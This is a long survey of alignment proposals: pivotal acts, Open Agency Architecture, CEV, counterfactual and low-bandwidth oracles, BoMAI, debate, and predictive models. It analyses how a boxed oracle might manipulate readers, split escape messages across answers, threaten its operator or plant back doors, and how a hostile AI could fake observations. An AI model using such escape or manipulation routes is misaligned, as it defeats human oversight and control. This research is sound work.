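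He argued that a project's competitors are about as capable as the project is, so any plan that people could devise and carry out unaided would already be available to everybody. The project therefore needs an AI that can think of things its developers were nowhere near thinking of. His example of a strong enough act was burning every GPU, the type of chip that companies use to train AI. His example of a weak act was having GPT-4 post well-informed arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be welcome but would do nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

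He would have accepted an AGI that did some decisive piece of engineering with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he was not asking for proof or perfection. To answer him, a defender of the plan has to name a specific output, not just show that rough checks are good enough for most purposes.

The most direct attempt, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, appeared on LessWrong a few months after Yudkowsky's list. It keeps Alice's box but replaces the fixed proof with an *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which a weak checker asks a much stronger prover random questions until a false claim would almost certainly have failed. This lets people verify answers whose ordinary proofs would be far too long to write out, including perfect play in many kinds of game. The post says this drastically changes the strategic picture, but rates the clearest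 use, finding proofs of theorems, as probably not pivotal. The main obstacle, which Alice also met, is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people most want answered.

Another attempt uses engineering as the checkable output. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that even an AI nobody understands should have to prove that each action it recommends stays within precisely defined limits. Cheap and very reliable hardware could check the proof, whatever the AI's goals. This could work for a strong output such as a new operating system, because people can specify quite exactly what it should never do. But a proof about an action in the world holds only for the model of the world it relies on.

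The emulated researchers seem to be the best counterexample. A researcher's colleagues have some skill in judging an emulation of her, since they can talk to the copy and compare it with her. They might still miss a small change in the copy's values, and the copy would have a great deal of subjective time to act on that change. The AI that designed the scanner would also have to be very capable at engineering, so people would need to limit what it could do with that ability. An AI that never modelled human minds in detail would at least find it harder to manipulate people, and Arbital lists such an AI, a *behaviourist genie*, among the kinds of task AGI.

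None of these examples is both strong enough and easy enough to check, so Yudkowsky's claim has held up for the proposals so far. The broader claim that no possible output could be both rests on the failure to find one and on the plausible idea that stopping all rivals takes a lot of power. It also assumes that a single output has to do the whole job, an assumption that some people who accept most of his reasoning reject.

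### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but took this as a reason not to plan a unilateral act at all. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) argues that planning such an act does harm even if nobody ever carries it out. If a laboratory intends to destroy everybody else's chips, other laboratories will fear that it will wreck the world by mistake, and will hurry to act first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to break property law and cross national borders by force. Its executives then have to wonder whether one of those people will leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

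Critch still wanted the outcome, but proposed that many institutions should bring it about in pieces. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it, each within its own jurisdiction. He expected the process to be safer and more practical to attempt, but did not predict that people would manage it.

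Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had written about burning GPUs to be frank about how alarming any effective act would be. He also asked what security meant here, since some attacks, such as Rowhammer, corrupt a chip's memory in ways that should be impossible under its logical design.

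A commenter who knew these attacks well replied that Rowhammer works only when many conditions are met, and that engineers can build simple, redundant machines that resist it. Another commenter pointed out that a monitor for rogue AI couldn't be simple, because it would have to take in data from untrusted machines, analyse it in complicated ways and accept regular updates. Each of these would give a superhuman hacker a way in. Proofs would therefore protect the simple parts of the immune system much better than the part that decides when to fire.

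Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as unmentionable. He argued that a cautious policy can cause less harm directly and still make harm more likely overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration restricted early COVID-19 tests, it reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing caused more harm. Bensinger expected the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless something stopped it, and expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he thought every unnecessary step added risk. He also argued that a project that had never felt free to discuss pivotal acts would have to improvise if one proved necessary. He suggested looking for acts less destructive than burning GPUs, giving the emulated researchers as an example, and choosing a process if that turned out to be the best option.

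The two sides differ mainly over how likely disaster is by default. Someone who expects it will accept more risk from an act than someone who thinks many small improvements could add up. Under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant compared AI with a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. Another replied that this general rule is weak evidence about whether AI is an exception. But Critch's warning about fear holds whatever the odds, and it applies to oracle-first teams too, because rivals can't easily tell whether a team is asking its oracle about alignment or about them.

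MIRI has since moved towards a collective solution. It lost confidence in the research it had started in 2017, and in 2021 and 2022 it was looking for more promising plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI by treaty while keeping access to current, safe applications. This would give people the stable period without needing an AI to create it.

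### Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a different way around Yudkowsky's dilemma. His *Open Agency Architecture* is meant to make a very strong output checkable by having people agree beforehand on a formal description of what the output must not do.

People would first use AI systems to help write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. Other AI systems would then search for a plan that does well in the model, and would have to prove that the chance of an unacceptable outcome, according to the model, stays below an agreed limit. Before anyone carried out the plan, a small, trusted program would check the proof and people would review the plan. The first such plan would be meant to end the acute risk period. Because the proof check does not depend on which system found the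 plan, the search could use systems that nobody trusts.

This gives Alice's proof oracle something useful to prove. The whole difficulty then lies in writing the model and the list of unacceptable outcomes, because a plan strong enough to stabilise the world would affect nearly everything in it. If the model leaves out a way of causing harm, the plan may cause that harm even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple's defenders can say that people are better at criticising a written model than at reading a superintelligence's intentions, and that many groups could examine the model at once. This is an advantage over trusting an oracle's argument, but nobody has written a model on anything like the necessary scale.

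The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds high-risk research, took up a narrower version in its Safeguarded AI programme. It announced £59 million for the programme, and Bengio joined as the programme's scientific director in 2024. The programme supports mathematical tools for writing models and proofs, and aims to build a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks what an AI may do in one safety-critical field, such as running an electricity grid. A grid is much easier to handle this way than the whole world, because engineers already have good models of it and can say what counts as a blackout. The programme may show whether the method works at that scale, but it has not produced a system that could carry out a pivotal act.

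### Choosing what the final system should want

If the act succeeds, people still have to decide how to use the time it gives them. For the final system, Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). A sovereign built on CEV would do what most existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves fully. It should leave alone whatever they would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings.

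Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the target for a project's second AI, after a task AGI has carried out a pivotal act. The project could name CEV early, so that people who disagree about values can agree in advance on how to settle their disagreement. The entry gives the example of ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they programmed in their own values, they would ask for glorious deaths in battle, but a good procedure would let them discover that they were wrong.

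But the Greeks would also want to see the result before they ran it. Looking could reveal a mistake in their program that might otherwise destroy them, but they might also be horrified at the lack of glorious deaths and override the result. Arbital suggests a single observer who may say only yes or no. A team that asked an oracle to predict what humanity would want on reflection would face the same choice. An oracle is useful here because the team could read the answer before handing anything over, but the team could also keep asking until it got an answer it liked.

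The team would also have to decide whose wishes to count. Arbital proposes counting those of all living humans, with a check by the project's contributors in case the majority turned out to favour something monstrous, such as keeping artificial people as slaves. One commenter replied that weighting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

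Thomas Cederborg found a worse problem, which concerns how the wishes are combined. One method that Yudkowsky had considered uses Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In Bostrom's original version, if the bargaining fails, a participant chosen at random decides everything. In a note that he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky explained Cederborg's objection with an example. Suppose that one person in a hundred sincerely wants everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Score a good future as +1, that suffering as −100, and a future with nothing in it as 0. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect

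0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than an empty world, so the other ninety-nine would give up the entire future to avoid being harmed. If the hostile group were two in a hundred, the figure would fall to −1.02, and the other ninety-eight would do better to accept a settlement worth −1, which is as far below an empty world as a good future is above it. The AI would produce these outcomes by following its instructions exactly. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random choice as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

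A designer can replace that starting point, but Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that doing so would not remove the underlying weakness. Under many proposals an individual has no special say over how the AI will treat her, so other people's wishes about her can outweigh her own. He concludes that a sovereign successfully aligned to the wrong target could bring about something worse than extinction.

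Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, proposed in 2024 that developers build an AGI that follows its users' instructions before they solve the alignment of values. People would then use the AGI to help solve that problem. Herd thinks such an AGI is easier to build than one with good values, and more likely to be built, because companies want products that do as they are told. His plan resembles an oracle-first plan with an obedient assistant in place of the oracle, and users could correct the assistant as they went along. It also leaves great power with whoever gives the instructions, and Herd has warned that conflict between people who control such systems could be catastrophic.

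Cederborg hopes that something like this happens, but does not think it removes the danger. In a discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he points out that people could still build a sovereign after the instruction-following system, and that Arbital's own route to CEV also passes through a limited AI. He also doubts that the pause would be long. Shutting down every competing project removes outside pressure, but the people who control the first system may still pressure one another. The system might not help them much with the choice, because they would have to know which questions to ask. The flaw in the parliamentary version of CEV was in a public proposal for years before Cederborg pointed it out.

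He therefore wants people to examine proposed targets now, before anyone has a system that could pursue them. This work can reduce the risk even if nobody finds a good target, because a hurried project will be less likely to adopt a bad one that people have already ruled out.

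## From 2017: oracle designs with safety proofs, and whether they can be asked for an agent

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rourke described two kinds of oracle that would have no reason, or no opportunity, to manipulate the people who read their answers. They deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is an agent that maximises a reward, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would earn it more reward than anything else could. An oracle in that position will always give an answer that gets it released.

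### The counterfactual oracle

The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a team asks what a company's share price will be in three months, and the oracle replies with a number, *o*. Usually the system shuts the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and the team reads the number afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* happens instead. The number then stays hidden from everyone for good, while an automatic checker waits three months, looks up the real price, *F*, and scores the oracle. The reward is

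R = I × S(F, o)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score for reporting the true average of *F*. A common one is −(F − o)². Under this rule the oracle's average score after an erasure is

−(variance of F) − (average of F − o)².

Since nobody has read *o*, the oracle can't change the variance or the average, so it does best by making *o* equal to the average. It gains nothing by tricking a reader, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads *o*.

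This also removes the incentive to give a *self-fulfilling answer*, a forecast that comes true because people believe it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was public, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of whatever the network had predicted. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make exactly 10.5. The counterfactual network learned to predict the fixed profit, and its public forecasts were therefore wrong. In the diagrams of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the real world has no influence on such an oracle's reward, so the oracle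 has no incentive to influence the real world. The design suits questions about coming dangers, an example in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), because people want to use those forecasts to prevent the dangers.

The proof assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the checker and that the team never puts the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the team did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

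The oracle's answers are only as good as the checker's scores. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, a team that asked whether an agent design was aligned would have to build the agent after an erasure, without the oracle's advice, and have an automatic system judge it, even though the plan is meant to avoid that experiment.

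The answer would also be too optimistic. If a design has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the checker, the oracle can earn a score only in the other 70 per cent of cases. It would therefore score best by reporting that the design is certainly safe. Wei Dai warned in 2019 that, for this reason, disaster forecasts from such an oracle could give people a false sense of security.

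### The low-bandwidth oracle

The *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a list of answers that the team believes to be harmless, so the answer that would free it is not available. People do read its choice. In one example the list, *L*, contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the team asks which share will do best over the next week. The reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Choosing the best share earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0.

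The oracle must care only about its reward for the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that look harmless individually. The team also has to avoid questions where the oracle's answer would determine which answer is correct, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A one-megabyte design for an agent has 8 million bits, so the oracle would need roughly 800,000 answers to specify it. At one answer a minute, day and night, that would take 18 months. If the team needed a week to score each answer, as in the stock example, it would take more than 15,000 years. Compressing the design to a tenth of its size would still leave about 1,500 years of work.

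Even with unlimited time, a long series of safe answers can be unsafe as a whole. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a team that trusts any message of up to five bits but wants an answer from 1,024 options, so it asks two oracles for five bits each. This works if the team can check one half before asking for the other. If it can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit if it lets them escape. A design document is close to the worst case, because nobody can score one line of a training program before seeing the rest.

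The team could instead write 1,000 designs itself, ask which is best, then write 1,000 variations on the winner and ask again. After three rounds, the oracle would have picked one design out of a billion using only 30 bits. This makes much better use of a short channel, but an oracle with bad goals could use the same choices to steer the result. Scoring the oracle's choices would also be difficult. For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project alongside one drawn at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. People can compare two finished projects, but they may not be able to tell which of two agents would stay loyal once it had power.

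### The 2019 contest

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either oracle. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* he judged that the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle had it tell people what they would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize for that oracle. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, over some future period. After an erasure, a machine-learning model compares the prediction with the posts people actually wrote.

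This is the most direct way to get alignment research from a counterfactual oracle, since it replaces a question whose answers nobody can score with one about what researchers will write. A team could read next year's work today, build on it, and ask again. However, the oracle would only bring forward what people were going to find anyway, including their mistakes and any flawed agent design they would have agreed on.

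For the low-bandwidth oracle, a participant called William_S proposed that people take a plan for an aligned AI and list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, people spend some time on it and on another chosen at random, and the oracle earns a reward if its choice proved more useful. An answer of a few bits can be valuable because a team may already have thought of the criticism that would defeat its plan without knowing that it deserves attention. People then check the criticism themselves.

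William_S shared the prize with Dai, whose winning entry came closer to a pivotal act. It asks the oracle where on Earth police would find evidence of the most serious crime being committed or planned. Dai thought this might support a minimally intrusive police state, perhaps to reduce the risk of human extinction. Naming one square metre of the Earth's surface takes about 49 bits, so the answer channel is not especially narrow.

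In another entry, Dai proposed an early version of the loop that Bengio's group later described, with a committee of people in it. The oracle predicts what the committee would recommend doing next, and the team does it. The committee could also recommend further questions, such as what would happen if the team took a certain action, and use the answers in its next recommendation. The safety proof covers only the oracle's answers, not how they are used in the loop.

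Other entries ran into self-fulfilling answers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wanted answers beyond what one person could work out alone. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automatic system would compare her answer with the oracle's. Dai pointed out that the oracle might slant its smaller answers to make her final answer easier to predict. Hubinger suggested giving a reward only when erasures had hidden all the smaller answers too. Dai replied that people would then have to do the whole job by hand. If each question split into ten and the splitting went six levels deep, they would have to answer more than a million questions.

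The largest of the minor prizes, $150, went to a participant called cousin_it for pointing out a danger that arises when oracles predict overlapping periods. Suppose a team asks for the most useful message that people could send back from next year. Those people may be reading a message from the year after, and so on for decades. If a hostile AI exists at the far end, it could write a message that people relay back and that helps it arise sooner. Leaving gaps between the predicted periods would break the chain, but would require worldwide coordination. He concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Dai thought this was too sweeping, partly because the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a different one. The danger is greatest for a team that wants decades of alignment research from its oracle, because its rivals may build a catastrophic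 AI within those decades.

The proof concerns an oracle that maximises its stated reward, but Hubinger and Paul Christiano worried that goal misgeneralisation could leave the trained system with some other goal. Hubinger expected most goal-directed systems produced by training to care about more than the erased answers. Christiano wanted evidence that training would find a system with the desired property, and did not think it enough to show that the property would earn the most reward. Part of the circularity objection still applies, since the team must already be able to give its oracle one exact goal. Bengio's group later tried to train in a similar indifference by keeping the consequences of an answer out of the training signal.

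### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) restricts the oracle's surroundings and leaves the questions open-ended. Its system, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door moves, and the remaining steps earn no reward.

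BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its reward in the current session only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that session's reward, so gaining power outside would not help it. In some sessions a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn without experimenting on its own. These sessions are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from them, and their probability falls towards zero over time.

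Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per session is at least as high as the mentor's would be. They assume that BoMAI initially gives some probability to the true account of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To guarantee this, BoMAI has to consider something like every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody could run it.

Their safety theorem deals with a subtler problem. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and BoMAI might model its reward as whatever number the memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all of its experience. But the wrong model would give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that will later change the memory.

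To prevent this, they give every model of the world an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory the model uses while predicting a session and β is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world during a session should take extra memory. With β at 0.1, a model that needs ten more units of memory starts out ten billion times less likely.

In a *benign* model, nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can affect its reward for the session. The theorem shows that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It assumes that the computer is free of tampering and that every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The theorem does not give the number of sessions this will take. For the sessions before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn that an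 open door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) look for support for the memory assumption in ten standard simulated environments, listing the narrowest successful neural network for each. Widths ranged from 8 to 24 in the three smallest environments and reached 400 and 1,600 in the two largest. But the two largest have the same number of state variables, so something other than size caused the fourfold difference in memory. They call the evidence preliminary, and the theorem requires a comparison between an environment and a larger one that contains it.

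BoMAI fits an oracle-first plan better than either of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, because the operator can ask it for a long document and discuss it. But the operator has to give the reward before anyone has tried the design. Cohen and colleagues say this rewards convincing answers, and correct ones only as far as the operator can recognise them. They do not consider this dangerous, since the operator can discover a bad answer and return better prepared. In the next session, the operator might ask for the best argument that a new proposal will fail.

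That works well for research that people can test safely, but a mistake in a very powerful agent may leave nobody able to return. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI could threaten the operator with harm in the outside world, and reply that he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. In an oracle-first plan, however, the operator leaves the room to build what BoMAI has designed.

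The theorem would still be useful to the team. A BoMAI that plans with a benign model gains nothing from what the agent does later, so it has no reason to hide a back door in the design. But it also has no reason to make the agent safe, and if the most persuasive design has a flaw that the operator can't see, BoMAI will offer that design.

### Getting true answers from a system that knows more

The 2021 paper describes two variants of BoMAI that are meant to reward correct answers. One uses *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs share the room with the operator and argue over a yes-or-no question. One earns the reward if the operator decides yes and the other if he decides no, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a false argument will be hard to sustain against an intelligent opponent.

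The other variant rewards the system for improving the operator's forecasts. After the conversation, the operator states how likely some event is. The system earns the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. If the conversation moves the operator from 50 to 90 per cent on an event that then happens, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. The method needs events that people can observe fairly soon, which excludes an agent's behaviour after a handover.

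Debate can let a judge oversee work too long for her to do herself, provided the work divides into small steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. One AI claims that a long computation will probably output 1, and supports the claim by stating a probability for each bit along the way. Its opponent can stop it at any step, and the judge then examines only that step. If the opponent never objects, the AI making the claim wins. An oracle-first team could check a long formal proof in much the same way. But an argument that an agent will behave well in new situations may be wrong because of something it leaves out, and then the opponent may have no single false step to challenge.

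The scoring rule in a counterfactual oracle gives a system that already aims for a high score an incentive to answer honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the different problem of training a system so that people can ask it a question and expect an honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates the two, and does not count a mechanism that extracts a system's true probabilities as a solution to the training problem. An oracle-first team needs to solve the training problem because many of its questions have no outcome that the team could safely use for scoring.

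A cleverer procedure for questioning may not help either. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who has to choose between an expert and a quack who pretends to be one. Let *v* be the lowest error rate she can guarantee if the expert always tells the truth. Whatever rule she commits to in advance for weighing what they say, she will choose the quack with probability at least *v*. The quack can always copy an expert's claim to be the expert, so a rule that made him admit the truth would have to give him at least as high a chance of being chosen as lying does. A team choosing between an honest oracle and a deceptive one would be in a similar position, and could do better only by learning more about the subject or about the oracles.

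In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) assumes that the AIs know the right answer and the human does not. The human takes each piece of evidence at face value, without asking why an AI chose to present it. Every AI can find evidence for any answer, with strength 1 for a false answer and 1 + λ for the true one, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to argue. Each AI mainly wants the human to choose its answer. It also gives a small weight, ε, to the human being right, and this weight can be negative.

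A single AI may then confirm the human's mistake. If λ is close to zero and she is more than about 73 per cent sure of the wrong answer out of two, one piece of evidence for the right answer will not change her mind. An AI whose goal is to have her choose its answer will therefore tell her what she already believes. This matters for alignment because a team working on it most needs the answers it does not expect.

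When there are several AIs, Sornwanee has them commit to answers one after another, each seeing the earlier answers, before they argue. The AIs that gave the winning answer share the reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to argue, and the AIs slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that an even number of AIs will then all give the true answer and an odd number will all give the false one.

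The cases of two and three AIs show why. With two, a split leaves one AI on each side, and the side with better evidence wins, so neither argues for the falsehood. With three, if the first two disagree, the third decides the result and gets the same share whichever side it joins. It chooses the falsehood because it slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The earlier AIs foresee this and choose the falsehood too. If instead the truth is slightly harder to argue and the AIs slightly prefer the human to be right, only an odd number of AIs gives the truth.

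These theorems cover only questions with two possible answers, and they assume that the AIs reason perfectly about one another and never make deals outside the debate. A team could still ask the AIs whether a design is safe, yes or no. But to decide how many AIs to use, the team would have to know whether the truth about the design is easier to argue for than the falsehood, and whether the AIs would prefer the team to be right.

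## 2022 to 2024: language models asked to do alignment research

The oracles that researchers designed between 2017 and 2021 were mostly theoretical. By 2022 developers had large language models, which were trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and would answer almost any question in ordinary language. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors wanted such a model to predict what human alignment researchers would write. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wanted to train a model to do alignment research, with people checking the results.

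### Predicting the research of another world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's training text to footage from a camera. A camera turns events into images, and the process that collects web pages turns events into text. To predict the text well, a model needs some picture of the world behind it, including who is writing and what has happened to them. A prompt then works as an observation. The model infers what kind of world would contain a document that begins with the prompt, and continues the document as it would probably continue in that world.

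A team could use a predictive model to get years of research quickly. It could show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for the report she would write a year later, and the model would have to work out what she had done in the meantime. It could also ask for the posts the Alignment Forum will publish in 2050. Wei Dai's entry in the 2019 contest asked an oracle for much the same thing, but his oracle had to be scored against posts people really wrote. Hubinger's group start from a model that has already learned to predict, so nobody has to wait for the real posts.

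However, the team can give the model only observations. It can show the model a document claiming that somebody has solved alignment, but it cannot directly tell the model that this has happened. Hubinger's group tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, Paul Christiano's research centre, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The added detail changed the kind of document the model was predicting. The text did not show whether the model was also making its best attempt at the problem.

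A model asked about 2050 may produce a document that someone could have written today and dated 2050, instead of predicting 2050. One GPT-3.5 model often classified news articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but not when the same articles had earlier dates. Hubinger's group consider this weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They suggest training on documents in date order, or labelling every document with its date and web address, so that a team could ask the model to predict a real future page.

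### Why the predicted author may be a misaligned AI

The more impressive the research a team asks for, the more likely the model is to treat it as written by an AI. Hubinger's group explain this with chess. An exceptionally strong game played in 1990 must have come from exceptional human players, but one played in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer.

Human researchers are also unlikely to write a full solution to alignment within a year. A misaligned superintelligence might write a false one to manipulate people who ask predictive models for help. If the model predicts that such an AI is the more likely author, it will write its best guess at what the AI would say. That guess could do harm even if the model is far from superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

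Some illustrative numbers show how strongly this depends on the request. Let *m* be the probability that the model gives to a hostile superintelligence being at work in the predicted world, and *h* the probability that people would produce the requested research if there were none. Hubinger's group assume that a hostile superintelligence could fake any observation the team asks for. The chance that it is the author is then

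m / (m + (1 − m) × h).

Suppose *m* is 1 per cent. If the team asks for research that people have a 10 per cent chance of producing, the chance that its author is hostile is about 9 per cent. If people have only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it, that rises to 91 per cent.

Using a model to predict the future is most dangerous when misaligned AIs are likely to appear, because its predictions will then be full of them. This is also when the plan is needed. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to appear, the method is fairly safe, but so is the world without it. Hubinger's group conclude that without some remedy the method would not reduce the overall risk.

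### Remedies

A team can try to lower *m* by describing a world in which nobody can build a superintelligence. The prompt might include a disaster that destroyed chip factories, or a nuclear war that set civilisation back but left enough alignment researchers alive to keep working. Nobody wants these events, but the predicted researchers only have to write down what they discover. However, the model may assign some probability to a superintelligence already existing and having forged the news of the war. Later events in the prompt cannot push *m* below the probability the model assigns to such an AI existing today.

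That estimate would be lower for a model trained only on older text, but the team would lose the newer data. The team could also remove everything written by AI systems from the training text, hoping that the model would learn never to predict an AI author. A superintelligence could get around this by persuading people to write what it wanted.

The team could also accept that AIs will write the research and describe a world where those AIs are probably aligned, for example because every major laboratory has adopted a particular safe method. The circularity objection applies here too, because the team would need to know which method to name, and could then use that method directly. Hubinger's group reply that a predicted world can have more cooperation and more thorough testing than the real one. Even so, they think this remedy depends on having a very good idea of how to align powerful agents,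 which nobody has.

The team can also ask for less at a time by dividing the work into many small questions, each about a short period, and asking them separately. It should not feed the answers into further questions, because a year's research is much less plausible if it appears overnight than if it takes a year, and the model will favour a stranger explanation. This rules out asking the oracle every morning what to do next. Asking many separate questions also makes it more likely that at least one answer will come from a hostile author. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of this, the team should expect about one such answer in every 100.

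Hubinger's group suggest making a list of increasingly ambitious requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further would only add risk. A fairly modest request would be to ask the predicted researchers how to use the predictor safely, a problem people are more likely to solve than alignment as a whole. At best, they think, careful prompting could safely get the model to do anything that some conceivable group of humans could do. Beyond that level, the model would have to predict an AI.

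Self-fulfilling answers, which Armstrong and O'Rourke had tried to prevent with random erasures, are also a problem. A prompt could state that people had agreed to ignore the model's output if a particular random number came up, and that it had come up. But another predictor might forecast what this one would have written, and people might read that forecast. Hubinger's group think the team probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI in it.

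### After the research arrives

Hubinger's group expects a team that gets good research from a predictive model to have little time to use it. The same model could speed up AI development in general, and rivals would soon have equally good models and might use them carelessly. Even someone on a careful team might ask the model about their great-grandchildren or future share prices and read something manipulative. The group therefore wants the leading developers to have plans ready for greatly reducing the danger, for example by advancing safety research or improving coordination between developers.

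Hubinger's group lists several uses for predictive models besides alignment research. A team could ask what the world will look like after somebody launches a particular AGI. If the model predicts a ruined world, the team can probably believe it and try to stop the launch, but a prediction that all will be well is weak evidence, because a hostile AI could make everything look fine. A team could also look for arguments that would persuade other developers to slow down, though the group warns that a model may produce convincing arguments for false statements. They expect progress to be gradual, starting with models that imitate one researcher on her best days.

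They also draw on an earlier analysis by Lucassen and others, which weighs the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe first against the risk of predicting a hostile AI. A more ambitious request reduces the first risk but increases the second. One argument for using a predictor at all is that the predicted researchers only have to find an answer, while the real ones also have to survive long enough to use it.

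The paper discusses conversion much less. Hubinger's group do not think careful prompting can align systems of unlimited ability, so people would have to build systems too capable for prompting to align by some other method, perhaps one that the predicted researchers had found. The team would then have a predicted document from a hypothetical world, probably written by a human researcher. A human author is less likely than an AI to have planted a back door, but the research could still be wrong, and the team would have to judge it as it would any other research.

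### Leike's smaller goal and the Superalignment team

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (March 2022), Leike proposed building a system just capable and aligned enough to do useful alignment research, rather than looking for a complete solution to alignment. The system would help people align its successors. It could work much faster than people and try many ideas at once. Leike wondered what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 ideas from a future language model would look like.

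Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, explained why a system built for alignment research should be easier to align than one that runs a company. It would need no internet connection, lasting memory or long-term goals, and it could know little about biology or human society. Leike thought that much alignment work takes text as input and produces text as output, so his system would be close to an oracle, but it would need to surpass people in only a few fields. He also recognized that its research would shape the next generation of AI, which would give a hostile system a path to power, so people would have to examine its work especially closely.

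One objection was that alignment research consists mostly of ordinary machine-learning work, so a system that could do it could also make AI more capable. Leike expected developers to automate machine-learning research anyway. He argued that automation would at least let a company turn computing power directly into alignment progress and move chips from capabilities research to alignment research whenever its safety methods fell behind.

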